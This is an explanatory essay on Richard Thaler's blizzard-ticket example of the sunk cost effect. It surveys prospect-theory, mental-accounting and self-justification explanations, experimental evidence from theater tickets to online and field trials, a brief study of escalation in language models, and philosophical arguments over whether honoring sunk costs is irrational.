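# Thaler's blizzard ticket and the sunk cost effect

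## What is the ticket example, and how did Thaler explain it?

The blizzard ticket is an example from behavioral economics of how money already spent can change what people do. In *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (1980), the economist Richard Thaler described a family who paid $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles away. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, but they go anyway, and say they would have stayed at home if the tickets had been free.

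On the day of the game, the $40 is a sunk cost, meaning a cost already incurred that no available choice can recover. The family are $40 poorer whether or not they go. The gasoline, the hours on the road and the risk of an accident are prospective costs, which they can still avoid by staying home. According to economics textbooks, only prospective costs and benefits should count, so the family should ignore the ticket price and go if they expect the game to be worth the drive. Whether a cost is sunk depends on the available options, not on the type of expense. If a neighbor offered $25 for the tickets that morning, $25 of the price would no longer be sunk, and forgoing that money would be a prospective cost of going.

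The family's choice breaks the textbook rule and is an example of the sunk cost effect, the tendency to use something more, or continue a project longer, because one has spent more on it.

### The versions of the story

The ticket example comes from something that happened to Thaler when he was a graduate student at the University of Rochester. He and his friend Jeffrey had two free tickets to a professional game in Buffalo, normally a 75-minute drive away, but they stayed home because of a snowstorm. Jeffrey, who was not an economist, then said, "If we had paid full price for those tickets, we would have gone!" Thaler tells this story in his Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth published. He told it again in a 2017 interview on the Nobel Prize website, *Richard H. Thaler*, and added that economics teachers have to train new students to ignore sunk costs, which would be odd if people already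 did so.

The published version reverses this. *Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2011) quotes it word for word. In that version, the family paid for the tickets and went, and the free tickets are hypothetical. Both versions contain one choice and someone's opinion about what they would have done otherwise. Jeffrey's opinion is very plausible, but it is a prediction about himself, and Thaler admits in the lecture that he began with anecdotes and no data.

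In a companion case from Thaler's 1980 paper, a man pays for a tennis club membership, develops tennis elbow, and keeps playing in pain. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, knew of no earlier direct test of either this case or the ticket example. They presented each to about 500 Americans in an online survey.

Later writers have altered the details. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell have a single person with a $40 ticket. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, call him Bob and raise the price to $100 to allow for inflation. The version with two fans comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), in which the psychologists Arkes and Blumer adapted Thaler's example. In their version, a man wins a football ticket in a radio contest and persuades a friend to buy one and come along. When a blizzard begins, the winner wants to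 stay home, but the friend protests that he doesn't want to waste the $12 he paid.

That adaptation is easier to picture, but the two friends may differ in how much they like football or mind the cold. Thaler compares a family with themselves, so their liking for basketball and their fear of icy roads stay the same and only the payment changes. Arkes and Blumer also give the friend a motive, dislike of waste, which the family in Thaler's example never mention.

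All of these cases involve using something one has paid for. The same effect is supposed to keep people putting money into failing projects. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, an article on the psychology of sunk costs, calls these "progress decisions" and separates them from "utilization decisions" like the one about the ticket. Its example of a progress decision is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which went ahead despite early cost overruns and unclear commercial prospects. The ticket is a cleaner example of the effect because nothing that happens at a basketball game will return the $40, whereas someone who keeps funding an airliner may hope that it will eventually make money.

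### What Thaler claimed

Thaler hypothesized that paying for the right to use a good or service makes people use it more, other things being equal. The word "positive" in his title is the economist's term for describing how people behave rather than how they ought to. He accepted the textbook rule as advice. In his Nobel lecture, he objected that economists used the theory of optimal choice both to define rational choice and to predict what people would do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded him the economics prize, said he first laid out his program of bringing psychology into economics in the 1980 article.

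Economists' standard reply to stories like Jeffrey's was that people make mistakes, but the mistakes are random and cancel out. To answer this, Thaler needed a reason to expect the mistakes to tend in one direction. He found it in prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

### The derivation

Prospect theory centers on the value function, v, a curve that gives the felt value of gains and losses measured from a reference point, such as what a person has now. A loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases, which is called loss aversion. People also feel each further dollar of loss or gain less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. For example, the difference between losing $10 and losing $20 seems larger than the difference between losing $1,010 and losing $1,020. Diminishing sensitivity makes the curve convex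 for losses, meaning that it drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

Now take a fan with a free ticket. Let g be the game and c the cost of enduring the storm. Suppose the storm is just bad enough to leave the fan indifferent between going and staying:

v(g) = −v(−c)

A fan who has paid $40 and stays home has a loss of 40, felt as v(−40). If this fan goes, the storm comes on top of the ticket price, and the total is

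v(g) + v(−(c + 40))

The fan counts the storm and the ticket price as a single loss. Starting from zero, the storm would take the fan down the steep part of the curve, but starting from −40 it takes the fan down a flatter part, so it hurts less. The game is as enjoyable as before, and that enjoyment was already enough to make up for the storm when counted from zero, so going is now better than staying home. Arkes and Blumer make this argument for a $12 ticket and point out that it works for any price above zero.

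In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value function as v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x dollars and −2.25·x^0.88 for a loss of x dollars. Suppose the storm is as bad as losing $30, which has a felt value of about −44.9. The game must then be worth +44.9 for the fan with the free ticket to be indifferent. A fan who paid $40 for the ticket and stays home has a felt value of −57.8. If the same fan goes, the ticket and the storm combine into a $70 loss, felt as −94.6. The game adds 44.9, for a total of −49.7, so going feels less bad than staying home.

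The payer would give up once the storm's cost exceeded about $37, compared with $30 for someone with a free ticket. Thaler's family would stay home on free tickets but go on paid ones, so the storm must cost them between $30 and $37, which is quite a narrow range for a $40 outlay. An exponent of 0.88 bends the curve only slightly, so on these estimates the explanation implies a modest effect.

The result comes from the bend in the curve, and loss aversion alone would not produce it. If the exponent is set to 1, which straightens the curve, and the 2.25 is kept, the $30 storm has a felt value of −67.5, so the game is worth +67.5. Staying home with a paid ticket comes to −90. Going comes to 67.5 − 157.5, which is also −90. The fan who paid is therefore just as undecided as the fan with the free ticket, and would be at any ticket price, because the ticket's cost lowers the value of going and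 of staying by the same amount.

The derivation also predicts the effect only if the fan combines the ticket and the storm into one loss and values the game separately. If the ticket and the storm felt like two separate losses, v(−40) would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. If the fan combined all three, the comparison would be between v(g − c − 40) and v(−40), with g now in dollars, and the fan would go whenever g exceeded c, at any ticket price.

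Some of Thaler's later work fits this explanation poorly. If the loss curve is convex, people should prefer to take their losses in one lump, and in 1990 he and Eric Johnson tested whether they do. As Thaler recounts in his Nobel lecture, the subjects preferred to keep losses apart, whether the losses were small or large, related or unrelated. This weakens the case for the crucial step in his explanation, but I wouldn't treat it as a decisive refutation, since a preference about how losses should arrive is not quite the same as how the second one feels.

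### Netting the ticket against the game

In the lecture Thaler explains the snowstorm differently, through what he calls mental accounting. A mental account is the set of costs and benefits that a person evaluates together, such as the price of a ticket and the pleasure of the game. Buying a ticket at the expected price does not hurt, because the buyer is getting something in return. If the storm keeps the family at home, they have to "recognize" the purchase as a loss, which they can avoid by going to the game. This explanation does not require the storm to feel milder because of the money they spent.

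Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, turned this idea into a model. Their consumer buys something at price p and then decides how long to use it, choosing the time t that maximizes

v(f(t) − p) − c(t)

where f(t) is the benefit from use and c(t) is the cost in time and effort. The price and the benefit share one account, and the cost of use stays outside it. The value function here consists of two straight lines. Above the reference point a dollar counts as a dollar, and below it each dollar counts more by a fixed loss weight. There is no diminishing sensitivity in the model at all.

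Their paper has no snowstorm, so the following go-or-stay version is an adaptation. Suppose the game is worth $30 and the storm costs $50, with a loss weight of 2.25 and a reference point of 0. With a free ticket, going comes to 30 − 50 = −20 and staying comes to 0, so the fan stays. With a ticket that cost p dollars, up to $30, going comes to 30 − p − 50 and staying comes to −2.25p, so going is better once p exceeds 16. Above $30, the account shows a loss even if the fan goes, but going is still better by 17.5.

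Loss aversion matters in the adaptation because the pleasure of the game reduces a loss, whereas Thaler's derivation treats it as a separate gain. Each dollar of enjoyment can therefore count 2.25 times, while the storm, which is outside the account, counts once. The two explanations also differ in how the effect grows with the ticket price. The table shows the worst storm that a fan would put up with if their limit with a free ticket is $30.

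| Ticket price | Thaler's derivation | Adapted mental-account model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $30 |
| $10 | about $33 | $42.50 |
| $40 | about $37 | $67.50 |
| $100 | about $40 | $67.50 |

With the convex curve, tolerance keeps rising slowly as the price rises, while with the kinked line it rises quickly and then stops, so cutting the price from $100 to $40 would not change anyone's decision. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues similarly note that in their own model a discount may not affect use where a surcharge would, and they ran two experiments with this in mind.

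### Waste, regret and self-justification

A value function describes the pattern of choices, but Arkes and Blumer complained that it doesn't explain why sunk costs are so hard to ignore. They argued that people go to the game because staying home would mean admitting that the $12 was wasted, which they hate to do.

Eyster and colleagues object to the waste explanation. Suppose that Bob pays $100 for a financial option instead of a ticket. Exercising it earns $180 in good weather and loses $20 in a snowstorm. If it snows, letting the option expire "wastes" the $100 just as leaving a ticket unused does, but it would be bizarre for Bob to exercise it and lose another $20. I think the objection succeeds if waste means leaving a purchase unused. It is weaker if waste means passing up a benefit that one has paid for, because the game still offers Bob some enjoyment in a snowstorm and the option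 offers him none.

Regret offers a related explanation. Arkes and Blumer say that the ticket buyer goes because he knows he would later regret having wasted the admission price. Standard regret theory likewise assumes that people choose so as to reduce their future regret. An earlier model of Eyster's, from 2002, instead concerns regret about past choices. If Bob goes to the game, the only earlier choice consistent with going is having bought the ticket, so he feels no regret. If he stays home, he regrets buying it, because he could have stayed home without a ticket and saved $100. Eyster and his coauthors now concede that this result depends on how one describes the evening. If Bob's choice is described as staying home with a ticket in hand, it is not consistent with never having bought one, so he can stay home without regret too.

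Their newer theory replaces consistency with self-justification. Suppose Bob's true enjoyment of the game is worth 180, the drive through the storm is as bad for him as losing 200, and the ticket cost 100. Going leaves him at −120 and staying at −100, so he ought to stay. But Bob also cares about whether buying the ticket was a mistake, and he can judge that by any tastes he can plausibly persuade himself he has. If he goes and persuades himself that the game is worth 300 to him, buying the ticket and driving through the snow seems no worse than never buying it. If he stays home, he has paid 100 for nothing, however much he persuades himself he likes basketball. He goes if the weight he puts on justifying himself is more than one sixth, where 0 means not caring about it and 1 means caring about nothing else. If the ticket had been free, he would have no mistake to justify and would stay home.

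This also deals with the financial option, because Bob can exaggerate his love of basketball but cannot persuade himself that he prefers less money to more. Eyster and colleagues think the same motive operates when far more is at stake. They cite a senior Irish Republican Army leader who said in 1978 that the years of violence had achieved virtually nothing, but that to give up would be to admit that people had died for nothing. (One could equally well read him as recoiling from waste.)

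Arkes and Blumer had considered an explanation of this kind, cognitive dissonance theory, and decided that it added little. The theory holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. It could explain why somebody who suffered through a blizzard enjoys the game more afterwards, but not why the buyer is keener to set out than the contest winner, unless paying for the ticket was itself a kind of suffering. In the model of Eyster and colleagues, the buyer is keener because only the buyer made a choice that now looks bad.

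One way to distinguish the explanations is to remove Bob's choice to buy the ticket. Suppose his employer deducts $100 from his pay for a ticket that he never asked for and cannot return. If the self-justification theory is right, he stays home in the storm because he has no decision to defend. If Thaler's derivation is right, or if Bob puts the price and the game in one mental account, losing the $100 makes him as inclined to go as if he had bought the ticket himself.

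## Do people who paid more really go more often?

All of these explanations assume that paying for a ticket makes people more likely to use it. Attendance records cannot show that it does, because of what economists call a selection effect. People who spend $40 on a basketball ticket usually like basketball more than people who take one for free, so more of them would go out in a snowstorm even if paying had no influence on them.

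Two possible effects of price complicate the debate over whether aid programs should charge for health products. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues quote an earlier trial on both possibilities. Households that pay more may use a product more because of a sunk cost effect, or because the higher price deters households that wouldn't have used it. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the price at random among people who have already decided to buy.

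### The theater tickets

Arkes and Blumer tested this with season tickets for the Ohio University theater in 1982–83. The first 60 people who asked for one at the ticket window were randomly assigned to pay the normal $15, $2 less or $7 less. The seller told those who got a discount that it was part of a promotion. Arkes and Blumer dropped six people who were buying as couples, because partners would decide together whether to go. That left 54 people. They then collected the color-coded ticket stubs after each of ten plays.

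| Price paid | People | Tickets used per person, first five plays | Tickets used per person, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets each than people in either discount group. In the second half the groups did not differ significantly. Arkes and Blumer thought it noteworthy that the effect had lasted six months.

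The result is fragile. With fewer than 20 people at each price, a few keen theatergoers could produce a gap of 0.8 tickets. The two comparisons (t = 1.79 and 1.83) pass the usual 5 percent threshold only on one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test requires a t of about 2. One-tailed tests were defensible because Arkes and Blumer had predicted the direction, but price had no significant effect in their overall analysis of the whole season.

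The pattern across prices is also odd, because a $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount did, whereas Thaler's derivation implies that the step from $8 to $13 should matter more than the step from $13 to $15. This may be noise, or buyers may have taken the price as a signal of quality, a problem that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues raise. Someone who unexpectedly gets money off may suspect that the theater is struggling to fill its seats, and the size of the discount would then matter less than whether there was one. Arkes and Blumer considered whether the discount groups had more money to spend on other entertainment, but $2 spread over a season comes to a few cents a week.

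### Imagined choices

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. In one by Arkes and Blumer, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. In the scenario, they then learned that both trips were on the same weekend and that they could not return or resell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan and 28 chose Wisconsin. Arkes and Blumer compared this result with economic theory, which says that all of them should choose Wisconsin. They did not test a group with equal prices, so it is unclear how many students would have picked Michigan anyway.

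Another questionnaire did have a comparison group. Some students imagined running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor started selling a better plane. Of these 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the research funds. Other students read that the company had not started the project and could spend its last $1 million on it. Of these 60 students, 10 said yes, and the numbers were identical when Arkes and Blumer raised the cost of the new project to $10 million.

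The gap is very large, but past spending may not explain all of it, because people may also want to continue a project simply because it is nearly finished. When Arkes and Blumer asked further groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially, the average answer was 41 out of 100 for the project under way and 34 for the new one. Some students may have continued because they were optimistic, although Arkes and Blumer point out that deciding to continue could equally have caused the optimism.

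*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), the largest test of something like Thaler's case, retested 13 psychological findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples. For the sunk cost item, participants imagined having a ticket to see their favorite football team play an important game on a freezing day. Some were told they had paid for the ticket and others that it was free, and they rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. The original 2009 experiment had found only a marginal difference, but the effect was among the ten that replicated consistently, with people expecting to be more likely to go if they had paid.

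Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, tested whether it matters who paid. One of his scenarios was Thaler's drive through the storm. According to *sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, people are more likely to say they would make the drive, instead of watching on television, if they imagine having paid $200 for the ticket than if they imagine it was free. Across eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola found that people also honor costs someone else has borne. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* summarizes one experiment in which participants imagined taking a slice of cake so rich that they were full after a couple of bites. They were more inclined to finish it if the person who brought the cake had paid $75 and driven 55 minutes for it than if it had been cheap and close by. It made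 no obvious difference whether that person was a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger.

This is hard to explain by self-justification, because nobody needs to defend a stranger's purchase, or by mental accounting, because the stranger's $75 is not the eater's loss. A dislike of waste explains it better.

In 2001 the marketing researcher Dilip Soman reported that people honor sunk money much more than sunk time, perhaps because they don't keep accounts of their hours as they do of their dollars. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of his studies with 821 Americans in a preregistered replication. In one scenario, participants had spent more money, or more time, on a theater ticket than on a ticket for a rock concert they would enjoy more. In another, they chose whether to finish a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump for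 an invention competition, after learning that the previous year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine.

| Share choosing the option with the larger sunk cost, or the same option with no sunk cost | Soman's original | Petrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Theater, more money spent on it | 61.7% | 48.2% |
| Theater, more time spent on it | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| Rocket engine, money spent on it | 55.1% | 31.0% |
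| Rocket engine, no money spent | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| Rocket engine, time spent on it | 20.4% | 34.5% |
| Rocket engine, no time spent | 19.0% | 7.1% |

Petrov and colleagues also found a sunk cost effect for money, but a weaker one than Soman had. They found less support for Soman's claim about time, because past time mattered at least as much as past money in the rocket engine scenario. Soman had also found that teaching people to think of time economically made them honor sunk time more, but Petrov and colleagues found no sign of this.

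These questionnaires may not all measure the same thing. Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, gave sets of standard scenarios to 395 people and found that answers to different scenarios correlated only weakly. If people had a general tendency to honor sunk costs, those who chose the Michigan ski trip should also be inclined to finish the radar plane. Answers about the ski trip may reflect a reluctance to waste money, while those about the plane may depend on ideas about how a company president should behave.

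*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled about 100 effect sizes from research between 1976 and 2013. It separated decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about continuing a project. The average gap between the high-cost and low-cost groups was 0.58 standard deviations for use and 0.44 for continuing a project, and the difference between the two was not significant. Training in economics made no reliable difference to either effect.

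By the usual conventions these are medium-sized effects, and much larger than one would expect from the gentle curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated. But the results varied widely, and most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 unpublished studies with null results to bring the average down to 0.2. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the published size could still be wrong.

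### Real money, time and effort

Economists have looked for the effect where it would be useful. If paying for a health product makes people use it more, charging a little could do more good than giving it away. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that most of these studies found no effect. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and found no sunk cost effect on its use. Cohen and Dupas found none for mosquito nets, and Ketel and colleagues found none for attendance at extracurricular tutorials. But in poor areas of Ecuador, Hidalgo and colleagues found higher attendance at schools where students had to pay for their uniforms.

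In the tutorial trial, students picked a closed envelope that determined their discount, so they couldn't infer the quality of the teaching from the price. However, only 327 people took part. A trial that split that many people evenly between two prices would probably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but would usually miss one of 0.1. Roth and colleagues criticize the Zambian trial because a household can store water purifier for later, so leaving it unused today doesn't waste it the way missing a game wastes a ticket.

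Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues designed an online experiment to avoid these problems. Their 1,806 participants first earned money in a memory game, then bought a ticket to a second game in which they were paid to count zeros. The ticket cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Participants knew in advance that the three prices were equally likely, so a high price was not a sign of a better game. The pay per round fell as they went on, and they could stop whenever they liked.

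Participants who paid $2.50 played 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid $0.50, in a game that lasted 13.7 minutes on average. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a one-sided p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. It became significant when the researchers left out people who had misremembered the price or the average bonus. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.3 minutes, or 0.2 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is far below the effect of 0.58 that Roth and colleagues found for use. Participants charged $2 more ended up $1.96 worse off, so their extra effort earned them only about 4 cents.

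The same team ran a field experiment on YouTube, where the sunk cost was time spent watching an advertisement. Across 11,328 videos, a browser extension randomly made the skip button appear after 0, 5 or 10 seconds. The 10-second delay made people spend 6.8 more seconds on advertisements than the 0-second delay, but had no significant effect on how long they watched the video. It also increased the share who left before the video began, from about 19 to 24 percent.

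It is debatable how relevant this is to sunk costs. While an advertisement is still playing, the remaining seconds are a prospective cost, and leaving is an ordinary way to avoid it. The estimate for viewing time is also imprecise, compatible with anything from about 21 seconds less to 17 seconds more. For videos under ten minutes, the team could rule out an increase of more than 2.4 seconds.

Other experiments with real stakes have found a clear effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people count letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a 10 percent chance of winning $10, then unexpectedly offered to swap it for a 20 percent chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned the lower chance, 62 (23 percent) kept it, compared with 14 of the 197 people (7 percent) who had received it as a gift. None of the 25 people who chose directly between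 the two picked the lower chance.

The comparison with the gift matters because people tend to value things more once they own them (the endowment effect). Ownership seems to account for about a third of the 23 percent, and the effort of earning the lottery for the rest. Some participants may have been confused, since people who scored higher on verbal reasoning were much less likely to keep the worse lottery. Ronayne and colleagues see this as evidence that knowledge helps people notice and resist the effect.

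Ronayne and colleagues also gave all their participants 18 hypothetical scenarios and, unlike Białek and Biesiada, concluded that a single underlying tendency explained most of the shared variation in the answers. The difference may be partly due to the answer format, because their participants used a six-point scale and Białek and Biesiada's answered yes or no. Even so, the scale they built from the best eight scenarios had a correlation of only 0.26 with keeping the worse lottery.

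The preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports two preregistered experiments on effort. People were more likely to persist with a task after putting in effort, even when stopping would waste nothing. They were also more likely to persist after a partner had put in effort. They persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, so concern for reputation may produce some of what looks like a sunk cost effect.

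With investments, the effect can reverse. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had participants put real money into a project and later decide whether to add more to continue it. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. Whether they were responsible for that first investment made no difference, which is a further problem for the self-justification theory. The researchers did find the usual sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios, but even participants who showed it strongly there showed the reverse with real money.

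Real stakes may not always remove the effect from investment. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* describes research by Guenzel on acquisitions by publicly held firms. Guenzel found that what a firm paid for a business affects how often it later sells that business, although on standard assumptions it should not.

### Why the results differ

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspected that the field trials had failed because they used discounts. In their mental-account model, a surcharge can affect use even when a discount does not. Their own data don't support this explanation. Raising the ticket price from $0.50 to $1.50 added about 0.6 minutes of play, and raising it to $2.50 added about another 0.5. However, the effect is so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two steps.

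The difference between imagined and real choices looks more important. People answering a questionnaire read the price seconds before they decide, whereas season ticket holders may have paid months ago. Roth and colleagues found that the effect on use shrinks with time after payment, which fits the fading attendance gap at the theater. People may also be bad at predicting what they would do. Jeffrey's remark about the Buffalo game was a prediction of this kind, and participants in the experiment by Negrini and colleagues predicted their own behavior badly. However, Roth and colleagues did not find larger effects in scenario studies than in other types of study. For decisions about continuing a project, the effects in scenario studies were smaller, though there were few other studies to compare them with.

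Using a ticket also differs from reinvesting in a project. A fan who goes to the game gets some enjoyment for the $40 without risking more money, while an investor who has lost $40 and puts in another $40 may lose both. Loss aversion could make the same person more inclined to use a ticket and less inclined to reinvest. That would explain how Negrini and colleagues could find a reverse effect without contradicting Thaler. It would not explain why people are so willing to finish the radar plane when the choice is hypothetical.

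Paying more probably does make people go more often, but by much less than they think. The best-controlled estimate of the effect of money is 0.09 standard deviations. It comes from people paid to count zeros, who may care less about losing $2 than a family does about a spoiled evening. None of these experiments randomized the price of a real ticket and then measured who went in a snowstorm.

### Tests on language models

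*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, August 2025) adapted a two-stage investment task for large language models. Psychologists use the task to study escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing project one has already invested in. Models that acted alone as investors or advisers showed little escalation, but groups of models with equal standing escalated almost every time. Such tests can show whether mentioning a past cost changes a model's output, which matters to anyone who lets a model manage a budget. They are poor evidence about what causes the sunk cost effect in people, because a model has not paid for anything and its training text probably includes both the classic scenarios and the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs. A correct answer may therefore only reflect familiarity with the problem.

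## Is it irrational to go because you paid?

Paying for a ticket may change behavior less than people imagine, but the textbooks call it a mistake to let the payment count at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The fan has lost the $40 whether they go or stay.
2. A cost that is the same under every option cannot be a reason to prefer one of them.
3. The fan would stay home if the ticket had been free, so, leaving the $40 aside, they prefer to stay.
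4. Therefore the fan should stay home.

In *Sunk Costs*, Robert Bass explains the reasoning with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A couple are halfway to a resort where they have paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit. Both feel slightly ill and expect a better weekend at home. Bass adds another couple with the same preferences and expectations, who paid no deposit but had $100 less to begin with. If the couple without a deposit should turn back, it is hard to see why the first couple should drive on.

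Bass usefully gives the other couple $100 less, so that both couples have the same money and the same choices ahead of them, and only their pasts differ. A fan with a free ticket, by contrast, is $40 richer than one who paid, and having more money can change what people want to do.

### What the habit costs

Philosophers often speak of "honoring" sunk costs, a phrase of Robert Nozick's that leaves open whether doing so is a fallacy. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Ryan Doody (2020) says that people honor a sunk cost when they choose one option over another but would have chosen the other if they had not sunk the cost, with all else held fixed. That last condition excludes some cases that look similar. Suppose someone paid $100 for an opera ticket and is still looking forward to the opera, but would never pay the $1,000 that a seat costs at the door. Without the ticket, they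 would stay home, but only because going would then cost $1,000.

Anyone who honors sunk costs appears to violate separability, the requirement that a choice at any point in a decision tree match the choice one would make if the tree began there. A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events. A fan who has bought a ticket goes despite the storm, but would stay home if the tree began at that moment, with the same ticket and storm but no earlier purchase.

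Going because you paid can leave you worse off. Suppose a ticket costs 40, and going to the game is worth 100 in fair weather and −30 in a storm, while staying home is worth 0. Ann and Carl must each decide whether to buy a ticket before they know the weather. If they buy, Ann will stay home in a storm and Carl will go regardless. In fair weather, each comes out 60 ahead. In a storm, Ann loses the 40 she paid, while Carl loses 70.

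| Chance of fair weather | Value of buying for Ann | Value of buying for Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 × 60 − 0.30 × 40 = 30 | 0.70 × 60 − 0.30 × 70 = 21 |
| 45% | 0.45 × 60 − 0.55 × 40 = 5 | 0.45 × 60 − 0.55 × 70 = −11.5 |

At a 70 percent chance of fair weather, both should buy, but Carl's habit leaves him 9 worse off on average. At 45 percent, Ann should still buy. If Carl foresees that he will go in any weather, he won't buy, and he misses a purchase that would be worth 5 to him if he could rely on himself to stay home in a storm. If he doesn't foresee it, he buys and can expect to lose 11.5. Ann should buy whenever the chance of fair weather is above 40 percent, but Carl should buy only above about 54 percent. Between those two figures, the habit can leave him worse off even if he never drives through a storm, because it can keep him from buying.

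Carl can't defend himself by saying that he is sticking to a plan. In the comments on a blog post also called *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) distinguishes choosing a plan and keeping to it from appealing to sunk costs later. He says that many critics of standard decision theory recommend keeping to a plan, but few recommend reasoning from sunk costs. The best plan here is to buy a ticket and go only if the weather is fair, which is what Ann does.

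Sticking to an earlier choice is easier to defend when someone has no settled preference between the options. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes an argument by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and that keeping to a choice gives them consistency and stability. This would support a fan who couldn't say whether the game was worth the drive, but not Thaler's family, who say they would have stayed home if the tickets had been free.

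### Is home with a wasted ticket worse than home?

The figures for Carl count an evening at home as worth 0 whether or not it leaves a ticket unused. Suppose instead that wasting a ticket he paid for is as bad for him as losing another 35. Once he has bought the ticket, staying home in a storm leaves him at −75 and going leaves him at −70, so going is the better choice given what he values. At a 70 percent chance of fair weather, buying is worth 21 to him if he goes in storms and only 19.5 if he stays home in them.

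Standard decision theory allows this, because it requires preferences to be coherent but doesn't limit what they are about. Carl has spent the $40 whether he goes or stays, but he wastes it only if he stays, so he can accept premise 2 and still have a reason to go. He can also reject the inference in premise 3, because staying home with a free ticket wouldn't waste his money.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a related argument about people whose preferences violate separability. They are usually criticized because they sometimes end up badly off by their own standards. The paper argues that this criticism fails if their attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what they value for its own sake. Similarly, Carl's losses prove him irrational only if he doesn't care about the waste for its own sake.

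In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Antti Kauppinen (2020) accepts that Carl is not irrational under the standard theory, and concludes that the theory needs amending. In his example, you have paid $120 to see a band called Televisionhead when someone gives you a ticket for the same night to The Fillers, whom you like better. You can coherently prefer The Fillers to Televisionhead and also prefer using the ticket you bought to throwing it away. With those preferences, it would even be irrational under the standard theory to see The Fillers.

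Kauppinen borrows his reply from the philosopher John Broome, who faced a similar problem with transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. People who seem to break the rule can always deny it by describing their options more finely. Broome answered that it is rational to prefer one alternative to another only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Kauppinen thinks using the Televisionhead ticket fails this test, because the money is gone either way and using the ticket does you no good. He proposes that a past investment is a sunk cost if and only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you.

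The −30 for going in a storm already includes the pleasure of the game, so the fan would be counting that pleasure twice by also treating it as a return on the $40 ticket. The fan needs a reason to think that waste is bad apart from the lost enjoyment, and it is hard to say what that reason could be when nobody else could have used the seat.

Kauppinen's reply seems right as a judgment about value, but not everyone who calls the fan irrational can use it. An economist who takes people's preferences as given can't reject this one on the grounds that nothing good supports it. Such an economist would have to show that the fan, on reflection, doesn't care about waste for its own sake. That may well be true of many people, but the economist has to argue it from their own preferences, not from the fact that the $40 is gone.

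Bass worries instead that the standard argument also counts against keeping promises. Suppose you promised to take in a neighbor's mail and then fell ill, so that the trouble of doing it now exactly balances the neighbor's annoyance if you don't. Someone with the same preferences and expectations who had made no promise would be indifferent, so by the standard argument you should be indifferent too, even though you promised.

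One could answer that breaking a promise would cause you to lose something you now have, your status as a promise-keeper. Bass suspects that this is a trick, because it relabels a fact about the past as a present asset. It would also allow the couple on the road to the resort to say that they are protecting their status as people who honor sunk costs. He concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, though he still thinks the couple should go home. Keeping a promise obviously differs from using the fan's ticket, because a promise gives somebody else a claim on you. But only the agent's preferences, assets and expectations count in the standard theory, so it has no separate place for claims.

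If the fan expects to feel guilty and miserable all evening about the unused ticket, going would avoid that future harm. In the example, guilt as bad as losing more than 30 would make it sensible to go. Kauppinen agrees, but follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly in saying that such a fan is making a forward-looking choice based on a feeling, rather than honoring a sunk cost, even if the feeling itself is irrational.

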